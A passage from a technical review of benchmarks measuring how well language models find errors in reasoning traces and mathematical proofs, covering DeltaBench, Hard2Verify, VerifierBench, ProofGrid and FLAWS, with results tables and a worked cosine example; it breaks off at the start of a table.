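In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured this structure by turning 1,260 outputs from three reasoning models and two chat models into graphs. Each node is a sentence or clause, and each arrow is a relation such as inferring, checking or contradicting. QwQ-32B's traces for problems from the AIME 2024 competition averaged 456 nodes. The reasoning models checked a recent step about 19 times per trace and a complete answer about 6 times. When they explicitly corrected a statement, the correction was more likely than the original to be right and to feed into a correct final answer.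 Most of the wrong steps in their traces played no part in the final answer. These results are approximate, because Gemini models drew the graphs and judged the steps.

The cosine problem from ProcessBench, whose answer is 152, shows what this does to the first-error task. An invented trace might have four sections:

- Section 1 subtracts 360° from 568° and gets cos 208°.
- Section 2 uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and gets 28.
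- Section 3 compares signs. Since cos 28° is positive and cos 208° is negative, it rejects 28.
- Section 4 uses the correct identity, cos θ = cos(360° − θ), but works out 360 − 208 as 162 and gives that as the answer.

The first error is in section 2, but the trace corrects it by the end of section 3. The error that makes the final answer wrong is in section 4. The first-error task would give full marks to a critic that named section 2, even if it had read no further, and no marks to one that named only section 4. If the last subtraction had been right, the trace would have reached 152 and would still have an error label at section 2.

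Labelling every part of the trace avoids this problem. Like Hard2Verify, *Beyond the First Error* (2025) counts steps that build on an earlier mistake as wrong, but it counts a step as right if it corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach. Section 3 would therefore be right, and a fifth section that kept calculating with 162 would be wrong.

Yeadon and colleagues do not count an approach as an error just because the model tried it and gave it up. For example, applying conservation of energy correctly and then dropping the idea is not an error, but applying it incorrectly is, even if the model later drops it.

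### How DeltaBench labels a trace

He et al. first split each trace into steps at its blank lines, but this produced too many steps for people to label, many of them trivial. So they used GPT-4 to group consecutive steps into sections, each covering one sub-task, such as analysing the problem or checking a result. They then divided any section of more than 50 steps into smaller ones.

Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates marked whether each section started a new strategy, was useful, contained an error, or contained a correct reflection. When they found an error, they also recorded the first wrong step in the section, explained the mistake and corrected it. Each trace had three annotators and two reviewers, and five more people made spot checks. Labelling one trace cost about $15.

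DeltaBench has 1,236 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Of these, 562 are on mathematics, 373 on programming, 154 on physics, chemistry and biology, and 147 on general reasoning. The traces average 4,418 tokens and 16 sections, and the longest has 13,246 tokens.

The team chose traces that were likely to be wrong. It automatically checked the final answers of about 16,100 traces and sent annotators traces from the roughly 35% that failed. This saved expensive labour but left the benchmark with too few sound traces.

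The labels also show that about 27% of the reasoning in the traces was redundant and that about 68% of the reflections did not lead to a right answer. The favourable figures in *ReasoningFlow* conflict with this less than they seem to, because they concern checks that changed something, and many checks only repeat an earlier result. Calculation errors made up 17.9% of QwQ's errors but only 3.1% of R1's, and R1's most common fault was bad reasoning.

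### Reasoning-trained critics lose their lead

Critics had to list all the wrong sections in a trace. He and colleagues scored each list by its precision, recall and ordinary F1, not the balanced F1 of ProcessBench, and averaged each measure over all traces.

| Model | Kind | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | chat | 57.2 | 37.4 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | chat | 49.9 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
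| GPT-4o | chat | 36.5 | 32.5 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | step scorer | 30.3 | 35.0 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 29.2 | 32.7 | 28.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | chat | 32.3 | 28.1 | 27.3 |
| o1-preview | reasoning | 27.9 | 30.6 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | chat | 30.1 | 28.6 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | step scorer | 28.2 | 29.4 | 26.4 |
| o1-mini | reasoning | 22.9 | 22.9 | 19.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | reasoning | 17.2 | 18.7 | 16.3 |

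GPT-4-turbo, a chat model that was already old by early 2025, came first. o1-mini trailed GPT-4o by 11 points, although it had beaten GPT-4o by 26 points on ProcessBench.

Two pairs of models give a fairer comparison because each pair shares a base model. R1 scored one point higher than V3 overall, flagging slightly fewer of the wrong sections but with better precision. It scored lower than V3 in mathematics (24.2 to 27.0) but higher in the other three areas, including science (34.8 to 27.4). Almost half the traces are in mathematics, so R1's lower score there largely cancelled its gains elsewhere.

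In the second pair, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored ten points lower than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct overall and scored lower in all four areas. On ProcessBench, the distilled model had found about twice as many errors as the chat model.

He and colleagues examined failed critiques and found two problems that were rare or absent in GPT-4o. The first was failing to follow the instructions. The R1-Distill models often answered the original question instead of reviewing the trace, and R1 and o1-preview also ignored the instructions in some cases. The second, common in o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, was accepting a trace as correct without checking it thoroughly. R1 also scored 36% lower when critiquing its own traces than when critiquing those of other models.

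These explanations fit what Khalifa et al. saw on short solutions, where the R1-Distill models often gave no usable verdict. A long trace may make the problem worse, because the prompt then contains thousands of tokens of problem-solving in the style the critic learned to write, and relatively little about reviewing it. He et al. did not test that idea separately.

Some of the distilled model's weakness is unrelated to long traces. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, reran the 2023 tests by Tyen and colleagues, in which critics look for the first mistake in short reasoning about simple tasks. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 89.4% right on arithmetic, against 44.0% for GPT-4, but did worse than GPT-4 on logical deduction (31.4% against 40.7%) and word sorting (30.7% against 35.0%). OpenAI's o3 beat GPT-4 on all five tasks,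 usually by a wide margin. So a distilled model's poor results are weak evidence about reasoning training in general.

Messy traces also cannot be the whole explanation. On OPV-Bench, DeepSeek-V3 condensed long traces into clean steps before any critic read them, and V3 still scored slightly higher than R1 as a critic.

### A metric that is lenient on false alarms

Every trace in DeltaBench was likely to contain an error, so a critic seldom lost marks for flagging correct work. In the four-section cosine trace, for example, sections 2 and 4 are wrong. A careful critic that flags only section 2 has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, for an F1 of 0.67. A critic that flags all four sections without reading them has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, for the same F1. A critic that flags nothing gets zero.

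In longer traces, flagging everything works less well but still earns a respectable score. If 3 of 16 sections are wrong, it gives

F1 = 2 × (3/16) × 1 / (3/16 + 1) ≈ 0.32.

That would beat every model in the table except GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. The assumed share of wrong sections is plausible because the weakest scorer, with a loose threshold, had a precision of 19%, about what it would get by flagging sections at random if roughly a fifth were wrong.

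Critics could rank differently if half the traces were sound. Suppose a critic scored 100 for passing a sound trace and 0 for flagging any part of it. A critic that scored 40 on flawed traces and passed 40% of sound ones would average 40. A critic more cautious about flagging errors, which scored 28 on flawed traces and passed 80% of sound ones, would average 54. DeltaBench cannot show whether GPT-4-turbo and R1 differ in this way because it does not measure how often critics pass sound traces.

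Results from the step scorers show directly how much measured performance depends on how readily a scorer flags errors. He and colleagues first flagged sections that scored more than one standard deviation below a scorer's mean. They then tried a threshold at the fifth percentile of all its scores, which flagged more sections. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rose from 29.2 to 46.5, higher than GPT-4-turbo, although the scores it gave the sections had not changed. Its recall rose from 30.3% to 73.9% and its precision from 35.0% to 39.8%. Precision does not usually rise when a scorer flags more sections. It probably did here because a trace with no flagged section counts as zero, and the looser threshold left fewer such traces.

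He and colleagues regard the higher figures as inflated, because a percentile threshold forces a scorer to label a fixed proportion of its material wrong. The objection is fair for a benchmark made up of flawed traces. But their preferred threshold is also derived from the benchmark's own scores, and neither method shows how a scorer would perform on a mixture of sound and flawed work.

The section that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored lowest was wrong in 49% of the traces, compared with 41% for the 72-billion-parameter version. Because this measure uses no threshold, a poor choice of threshold can't fully explain the larger model's lower F1.

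The critics' accuracy on the first error is inconclusive. GPT-4-turbo scored 57.0%, V3 31.7% and R1 29.9%. For every critic with both figures, this accuracy is within one percentage point of its recall, so critics probably got credit whenever they flagged the first wrong section, even if they flagged others too. If so, a critic that flagged every section would have scored 100%.

GPT-4-turbo's first place is therefore open to doubt. It flagged a far larger share of the wrong sections than any reasoning-trained critic, but it may also have flagged many sound traces. The tie between R1 and V3 is more credible because their recall and precision were both similar.

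### Length and type of error

Critics did worse on longer traces. R1 and GPT-4o did well on traces of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, but the performance of all the critics had dropped considerably by 4,000 to 7,000. The step scorers' performance was steadier, though lower. He and colleagues attribute this to scorers working through the sections in order, while a critic has to review the whole text at once.

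Longer traces also tend to come from harder problems, so part of the fall may have little to do with length. The metric also contributes, because flagging every section gives an F1 of 0.29 when one section in six is wrong but only 0.10 when one in twenty is. The scorers were tested on the same problems with the same metric and showed no similar fall. This is some evidence that length itself hurts the critics, though not strong evidence, because scores that start low have less room to drop. A cleaner experiment would give the same critic each trace both whole and in pieces.

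Most models were best at spotting calculation errors and worst at spotting strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 of 36 on calculation errors and 23 on strategy errors. A critic can check a calculation by redoing a single line, but to flag a bad strategy it must recognize that a whole approach cannot work, perhaps before the trace contains any false statement. Traces also contain many choices of strategy, including some that the model later reverses.

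### Step scorers built for traces

Step scorers learn mostly from finished solutions. To test whether they also work on traces, Zou and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B score the traces and final responses that R1 and a Gemini reasoning model produced for 1,000 problems. The two models' scores were fairly distinct for final responses but overlapped heavily for traces. This overlap doesn't prove that the scorer fails on traces, since a good scorer would also give similar scores to equally good traces.

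For their second test, Zou and colleagues took the 1,000 traces that each scorer rated highest out of 59,000 Gemini traces, and fine-tuned the chat model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each set. The table gives the percentage of problems that each resulting model solved.

| Training traces | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.7 | 20.0 | 68.4 | 34.8 |
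| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, scoring traces | 13.3 | 6.7 | 67.8 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scoring traces | 33.3 | 26.7 | 77.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scoring final responses | 36.7 | 26.7 | 77.8 | 40.9 |
| Human choice | 33.3 | 33.3 | 78.8 | 41.4 |

Math-Shepherd's choices were worse than random ones on all four tests. The Qwen scorer did much better, and ignoring the traces improved its choices slightly. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a 3.3-point difference there is one problem.

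Zou and colleagues then built ReasonFlux-PRM, a scorer trained on 10,000 pairs of traces and final responses. Its training target for each step s_t of a trace combines three scores:

- Alignment is the similarity in meaning between s_t and the corresponding step a_t of the final response, sim(Φ(s_t), Φ(a_t)), where Φ is a network that turns text into a vector.
- Quality is a judgement by a strong chat model, such as GPT-4o, of whether the step is sound in context.
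- Coherence measures whether the step fits the one before it better than steps from unrelated traces do.

A softmax, which gives larger scores more weight, combines the three. Another reward covers the trace as a whole.

A useful step that does not resemble the final response can still earn a high quality score, so the design allows for detours. The same flexibility can give wrong steps too high a total. For example, a step with an alignment of 0.9, a quality of 0.1 and a coherence of 0.5 has a plain average of 0.50, but the softmax weighting raises its total to about 0.60, even though the judge rated the step nearly worthless. Alignment is also a doubtful guide to correctness. The false cosine identity and the true one differ by a minus sign, so their vectors are probably close together, and if the final response is wrong, the steps that led to it score well on alignment. The formula also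 pairs step t of the trace with step t of the response, as though both had the same number of steps.

Fine-tuning on data chosen by the 7-billion-parameter ReasonFlux-PRM produced better models than fine-tuning on data chosen by people or by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. The average gain from fine-tuning was 12.1%. Using ReasonFlux-PRM's scores as a reward in reinforcement learning added 4.5%, and using them to pick the best of several answers added 6.3%. These figures measure how well other models solve problems, not whether ReasonFlux-PRM can find the section where a trace goes wrong.

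### Planting wrong thoughts

Another way to study error-finding in traces is to insert a known error. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* with R1-Distill models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They inserted empty rambling, text that addressed an unrelated question, text that addressed a slightly altered version of the right question, and traces that addressed the right question but reached a wrong answer. The wrong-answer traces, which a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote, are the most relevant to critics.

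Yang and colleagues first asked the larger models to judge the text. The models nearly always recognised rambling and irrelevant material, but they were poor at spotting wrong reasoning, and much worse at it than at solving the same questions. They also tended to start solving the question even when told not to, so the researchers had to force each model to begin its reasoning with words about the judging task.

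They then inserted the same text at the start of a model's own reasoning and let the model continue. Accuracy fell with every kind of text, by 92% in the worst case. Adding the words "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points after wrong reasoning or a full trace about an altered question, but accuracy was still at most about half its normal level. Telling the model in the prompt to look for mistakes had almost no effect.

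The results of von Recum and colleagues seem to show the opposite. They took traces in which nine open reasoning models had solved a problem correctly, cut each trace at one of five points, and added a wrong step, a false fact or some other disturbance. Each model then continued its own trace eight times. On 600 competition problems, for most models, more than half of the eight continuations still reached the right answer in almost every case. The strongest stayed above 99% on this measure even when five wrong steps were added in turn, with reasoning between them.

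Yang and colleagues planted whole lines of reasoning written by another model, often ending in an answer, whereas the later study planted one bad step in a model's own otherwise correct work, on a problem that all nine models could solve. A model therefore seems able to reject an isolated mistake but not to recover from an argument that is wrong from the beginning. A critic's task is more like facing such an argument, since many of the traces that most need review contain a consistent wrong approach.

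Both studies also looked at phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". In the later one, such expressions of doubt became more common just after a disturbance, and slightly more so in traces that went on to recover. Rewriting a trace in a more assured style, with its content unchanged, cut the share of doubtful sentences from about 15% to 7% and lowered accuracy more consistently than planting errors did. But models that express doubt don't always recover. Yang and colleagues read 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model after a short irrelevant thought, and 29 of them included self-checking. The model had checked details of the irrelevant argument without noticing that it was answering the wrong question, so a critic that took such phrases as a sign of careful work would have been misled.

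A model can also reach the right answer without correcting the errors in its trace. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, researchers planted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of three R1-Distill models on grade-school problems. The models corrected fewer than 6% of the mistakes in their written reasoning. In 55% to 78% of cases, the mistake carried through to the end of the trace, but the model still gave the right answer. Qwen3-4B corrected 42.7% of the mistakes in its written reasoning, and 81.9% on harder problems.

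Without planted mistakes, this happened in under 2% of cases for every model, so the result is little evidence of how often natural traces mislead. It does show that a model does not always reach its answer through the working it writes out.

### Results with newer critics

Some of the critics in these experiments are nearly two years old. *ReasoningLens* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on LensBench, a set of 130 long traces. GPT-5.4 selected traces without apparent errors and rewrote parts of them to introduce faults, and people checked the results. The critic works inside a larger system that reads the trace piece by piece, keeps a compressed memory of earlier pieces and can use tools to check a claim. This design addresses the difficulty with length that DeltaBench exposed.

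The table gives ordinary F1 for three of the five kinds of fault, along with the overall score.

| Critic | Logical errors | Knowledge errors | Formal errors (such as arithmetic or syntax) | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.3 | 65.1 | 86.0 | 82.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 55.1 | 47.6 | 80.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 45.0 | 50.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 54.0 | 46.7 | 60.3 | 74.0 |
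| Qwen3-32B | 34.6 | 39.0 | 46.2 | 66.3 |

The overall scores are about twice the best on DeltaBench, but they include needless repetition and unsafe content, two kinds of fault that have little to do with correctness. Four of the five critics scored above 91 on unsafe content. Without those two kinds, the plain average is 70.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 39.9 for Qwen3-32B. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, because the rest of the trace is sound.

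Every critic did worse on logical errors than on formal ones, which closely parallels the gap between calculation and strategy errors on DeltaBench. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found only 48.2% of the logical errors. The newer models are clearly better at this task than Qwen3-32B, a model from 2025, but Zhang and colleagues' scores do not separate the effect of reasoning training from that of the memory and tools.

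Even clearly laid-out solutions are difficult to check when the problems are hard enough. In September 2026, Yeadon and colleagues tested eight critics, ranging from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, on 237 solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the solutions as numbered steps rather than long raw traces. Without the reference answer, the critics averaged 63.7% balanced accuracy at deciding whether a solution contained an error, compared with 50% for guessing.

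## Errors that strong reasoning critics still miss

On hard proofs, weaker critics fail mostly by missing errors. Stronger critics catch far more of them, but they still accept plausible arguments that are incomplete, and some also object to sound proofs.

### Weaker critics pass almost everything

Pandit and colleagues had 23 critics label every step of the olympiad-level solutions in Hard2Verify. The table gives percentages for eight of the critics, from best to worst. The last column is the share of flawed solutions in which the critic marked no step as wrong.

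| Critic | Wrong steps caught | Right steps passed | Flawed solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.7 | 94.4 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6 | 88.2 | 9.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.7 | 94.5 | 20.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7 | 97.5 | 41.1 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 36.5 | 97.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.3 | 96.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.2 | 84.4 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 10.1 | 98.4 | 83.5 |

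Error recall falls towards zero down the table, while the share of correct steps passed mostly rises towards 100%. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct passed 98.4% of the correct steps and 89.9% of the incorrect ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does not fit the pattern. It rejected 15.6% of the correct steps and 13.2% of the incorrect ones, which is slightly worse than labelling at random.

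The benchmark's strict labelling rule could exaggerate the problem, because a critic that flags the original mistake but not the steps built on it gets a low error recall. The last column avoids this by counting a solution as rejected if the critic flags any step. Llama still flagged no steps in 132 of the 158 flawed solutions, and GPT-5 flagged none in 10.

The ranking roughly follows the models' ability to solve very hard problems. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a critic may need a minimum level of that ability to find errors in solutions to such problems.

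### Two steps that a critic let through

Pandit and colleagues read critiques by ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-ranked reasoning model, to see what kind of error it missed. The model repeatedly accepted claims that a solution had only partly justified.

In one example, Seed-OSS-36B missed an error that human annotators caught in Gemini 2.5 Pro's solution to a problem from the 2023 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist. Gemini showed that an equation held for a single input, then treated it as true in general and equated the coefficients of the two sides. Agreement at one input doesn't justify that step, since x² and 2x − 1 both equal 1 at x = 1 but have different coefficients. Two polynomials of degree at most d are guaranteed to be identical only if they agree at d + 1 or more different points.

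The other example comes from the 2024 shortlist. The problem asks for all real numbers α such that

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. The answer is the even integers, so a proof has to show that every other number fails. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote α as m + β and dealt with the case where m is odd and β is at least 2/3 but less than 1. The annotators pointed out that it had ignored the case where m is even and β lies between 0 and 1/3.

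The number 2.2 belongs to the missing case. It does fail the condition, because the first five terms are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 11, and their sum, 31, is not a multiple of 5. A critic that tested the proof's conclusion on 2.2 would therefore have found nothing wrong. It would have found the gap only by checking which of the proof's cases covers 2.2.

The annotators also complained that Claude used Weyl's equidistribution theorem in the same step without saying which estimate it was taking from the theorem or how it chose n. The theorem concerns how evenly the multiples of an irrational number spread out once their whole-number parts are removed. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step anyway.

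### Why gaps are harder to catch than false statements

A critic can refute a false statement by redoing a calculation or finding one counterexample. Neither method exposes an inadequate proof of a true statement, because the statement passes every test. The critic has to work out what a complete proof would need and find what is missing. For a proof by cases, this means listing the cases independently, which is itself a small problem to solve.

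When a proof's gap is a missing case, there is no concrete step to mark as wrong, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge in their instructions to annotators. The first-error task suits such proofs badly because it requires a step number.

Every written proof leaves something out, so a critic also has to judge which omissions matter. Annotators for Hard2Verify could accept a phrase such as "by a similar argument" only after checking that the earlier result's assumptions held in the new case and that its reasoning still applied. A model has to reconstruct the skipped argument to make the same check.

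The critics did not receive those instructions. Their prompt defined a step as correct if its content was correct and consistent with the problem and the earlier steps. It included an instruction to reject anything built on an error, but did not mention missing cases or inadequate justification. A true but unproved step arguably meets that definition. The critics may therefore have missed some errors because of the prompt, although GPT-5 caught most of the wrong steps with the same one.

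*FormalProofBench* (2026), which tests whether models can write proofs that a computer can check, warns that even expert human reviewers can also overlook gaps, such as a missing case or an appeal to a lemma that does not exist. The paper gives this as a reason to use formal proofs, but does not measure how often reviewers miss such gaps.

### Stronger authors make errors that are harder to find

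How easily a critic finds an error also depends on which model wrote the solution. Zhou and colleagues used each of 15 models as both a solver and a critic. When the solver was stronger, the critics' error recall was substantially lower, while their acceptance rate was only slightly higher. Problem difficulty mainly affected how many correct solutions the critics accepted.

A likely reason is that strong models avoid obvious mistakes, so the mistakes they do make tend to be subtle. Strong models also fail mainly on hard problems, but recall did not fall steadily with difficulty, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the result.

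Missed errors matter when a critic filters solutions before anyone uses them. After GPT-4o removed the solutions it judged wrong, the accuracy gap between Google's Gemma-2 9B and 27B models shrank by 75.7%. The filter helped the smaller model more because its errors were easier to find. With strong solvers, GPT-4o was hardly more useful than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither helped much.

Zhou and colleagues mostly tested chat models, and they judged solutions only by their final answers. Hard2Verify gives some evidence from reasoning models and step-level labels. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged solutions written by all three, and all three caught Claude's errors most easily. Claude was the weakest solver, with only 4 of its 72 solutions correct at every step.

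GPT-5 and Gemini both had their lowest error recall on Gemini's solutions, even though GPT-5 was the strongest solver and got more solutions fully correct than Gemini did. Gemini also accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's.

Pandit and colleagues also found that, for most problems, a model judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. They take some encouragement from this, since it suggests that checking is easier than solving. But a critic only has to do slightly better than approving every step to exceed the solver's score. If 60% of a solution's steps are right, a critic that approves them all is also right 60% of the time.

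### Graduate-level proofs

In July 2026, Kong and colleagues released VerifierBench as part of AdvancedMathBench. Its 888 model-written proofs range from undergraduate coursework to doctoral qualifying exams. A mid-sized model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, judged each candidate proof several times, and the team removed the proofs that the model found easy to judge. Most of the remaining proofs were plausible and had received inconsistent verdicts, so critics would probably do better on an ordinary mixture of proofs.

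The table gives results for six of the eleven critics at their highest effort settings. In the last two columns, a rejection counts only if the critic's explanation also agrees with the experts' analysis. The open model gpt-oss-120b made that comparison, and its judgments matched human assessments 96.7% of the time.

| Critic | Sound proofs passed | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1, verdict only | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason | Balanced F1, with reasons |
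|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 55.8% | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 55.1% | 64.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 73.9 | 51.5% | 63.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 39.1% | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 35.0% | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0 | 32.0% | 47.9 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest score when the scoring took the critics' reasons into account, though its lead over GPT-5.5 was negligible. Even these two found a correct reason for rejection in only a little over half of the flawed proofs.

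A model that writes proofs well can still be a lenient critic. In the proof-writing half of AdvancedMathBench, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked second on undergraduate problems, with 59.0% of its proofs accepted, behind GPT-5.5 at 64.5%. As a critic, it passed 62% of the flawed proofs, about as many as gpt-oss-120b, which wrote acceptable proofs for only 20.5% of the same undergraduate problems.

Kong and colleagues examined this relationship across eleven models, using 31 doctoral-level problems that appear in both halves. They measured it with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. Proof-writing had a correlation of 0.78 with error recall, −0.49 with the acceptance rate, and only 0.21 with balanced F1. With so few models, the last two could easily be due to chance. The first is stronger evidence that better provers catch more errors,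 even if they are not better critics overall.

In the verdicts analysed, GPT-5.5 accepted 112 flawed proofs as correct. In 74 of these, the main fault was in the reasoning, such as an unjustified leap, a circular argument or a false claim. Another 25 had structural faults, such as an incomplete argument. Only 11 used the wrong strategy altogether, though critics of long reasoning traces were worst at detecting this kind of error.

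These counts don't show how much harder gaps are to catch, because the reasoning category mixes false claims with unproved ones, and Kong and colleagues don't report how many faults of each kind GPT-5.5 caught. The structural faults are still notable because they caused only 2 of the 94 failures in GPT-5.5's own proofs. The model can evidently miss that someone else's argument is unfinished even though it nearly always finishes its own.

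With targeted training, a model caught many of the missed errors. Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B with reinforcement learning and tested it on 94 held-out proofs.

| Training | Sound proofs passed | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
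| More expert annotations added | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs added as sound examples | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Eight runs, accepting only if all pass | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

GPT-5.5 scored 70.6 on the same proofs, and the trained critic scored higher even before using eight runs. The extra annotations came mostly from flawed proofs, which made the critic too ready to reject. To correct this, the team had models repair flawed proofs by following the experts' corrections, then added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs as examples of sound work. However, 94 proofs is a small test, and the training data may have included other proofs of the same problems.

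### Objections to sound proofs

GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 sound proofs in VerifierBench. Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness. GPT-5.5 objected when proofs skipped steps that mathematicians conventionally leave out, stated something in an equivalent way, or used harmless variations in notation. The untrained Intern-S2-Preview-35B wrongly rejected only 17 sound proofs, but it passed 251 flawed ones.

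A critic that is lenient about omissions therefore overlooks a missing case that invalidates the proof, while a strict one demands a line that any trained reader could supply. Adjusting the critic's overall strictness can't prevent both errors, because the critic has to work out whether each missing piece would be easy to fill in.

The experts also label a proof as sound if its errors are easy to repair, so a critic can be right about a gap and still get the verdict wrong. Some objections may expose mistakes in the labels, as some of GPT-5's did in the review by Huang, Tang and colleagues.

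A person who has to follow up each rejection will spend a larger share of that time on sound proofs when errors are rare. Suppose that 10 of 100 proofs are flawed and the critics perform as they did in VerifierBench. GPT-5.5 would reject about 7 of the flawed proofs and 19 of the 90 sound ones, so 72% of its rejections would be mistaken. Claude Opus 4.8 would reject about 4 flawed proofs and 3 sound ones.

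Experts took an average of 63 minutes to review an annotated solution for Hard2Verify. At about an hour per rejection, checking GPT-5.5's false alarms would take 19 hours, compared with 3 for Claude's, but GPT-5.5 would catch three or four more flawed proofs. The extra time could be worthwhile for a journal but not for a student checking routine exercises.

A reader can check a counterexample in minutes, but an objection that a step lacks justification takes longer to assess, because the reader may have to try to construct the missing argument to find out whether one exists.

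### Errors that models recognise in isolation

Models sometimes make mistakes in a proof that they would never accept if they saw them in isolation. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) introduced ProofGrid, a set of tests in which models write and check proofs in a simple logical notation. Software can check every step, so the results don't depend on human graders.

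In one proof, GPT-5.2 derived A15 from "A16 or A15", which is invalid because A16 could be true and A15 false. Gemini 3.1 Pro derived A4 from A10 and "if A4 then A10", which is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou collected 928 invalid inferences, one from each logically flawed proof by nine leading models. They then asked each model whether the conclusions of its own inferences followed. The models rejected every inference and gave suitable counterexamples. On average, they rated the errors below 2 on a scale from 1 (trivial) to 5 (very hard).

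All 928 inferences were invalid, so a model that rejected everything would also have scored perfectly. The counterexamples make it unlikely that the models did this, because a model cannot produce a correct one without understanding why the inference fails. The models evidently had the knowledge they needed and failed to apply it while managing a long proof. This fits the earlier finding that critics do better when they check each step in a separate run. But separating the steps helps only if each inference is written out, as it is in this notation, so it would not expose a case that the proof leaves out.

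ProofGrid also tests critics on whole proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou took 300 sound proofs and planted a faulty step in 53 of them, for example by negating a step's conclusion. The table gives results on those 53.

| Critic | Flawed proofs rejected | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 91% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91% | 75% |
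| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 64% |
| o3 | 75% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 (chat) | 100% | 2% |

The best critics caught almost all of the planted errors. However, the errors were simple, and the proofs contained no prose and no skipped steps, so a critic never had to decide whether an omission mattered. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well critics catch subtle errors in ordinary mathematical writing.

GPT-4.1 rejected every flawed proof, but it also rejected about 98% of the sound ones. On Hard2Verify, the same model had accepted most steps, right or wrong. A weak critic that cannot follow the mathematics may therefore approve it when it reads fluently and object when the notation is unfamiliar.

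In this test, every model rejected more sound proofs than it passed flawed ones. But there were nearly five times as many sound proofs as flawed ones, so comparing error rates can give a different result from comparing counts. GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected 12% of the sound proofs and passed 9% of the flawed ones. DeepSeek Reasoner passed 53% of the flawed ones.

### Errors planted in research papers

Research papers are much longer than olympiad solutions, and finding an error in one section may require remembering another. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested critics on 713 altered versions of machine-learning papers, each with one planted error. Some papers appear in two versions. The original papers had all passed peer review for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning.

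Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 listed a paper's main claims. For each one, the model then rewrote one or more passages to introduce a conceptual error that would undermine that claim. The rewritten text had to fit its surroundings, and a reader had to be able to detect the error from the paper alone. Human annotators checked 118 planted errors and judged 110 valid.

Xi and colleagues then removed the errors that were easy to find. They gave each paper to a fresh copy of the model that had planted the error, told it that the paper contained one, and discarded the error if the copy found it. After this and the other filters, only 5% of the errors planted by GPT-5 and 32% of those planted by Gemini remained.

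Five critics each read the finished PDFs and returned up to ten suspect passages, starting with the most serious. The table gives the share of planted errors that appeared in the first one, three or ten passages.

| Critic | First passage | First three | First ten | Average passages per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
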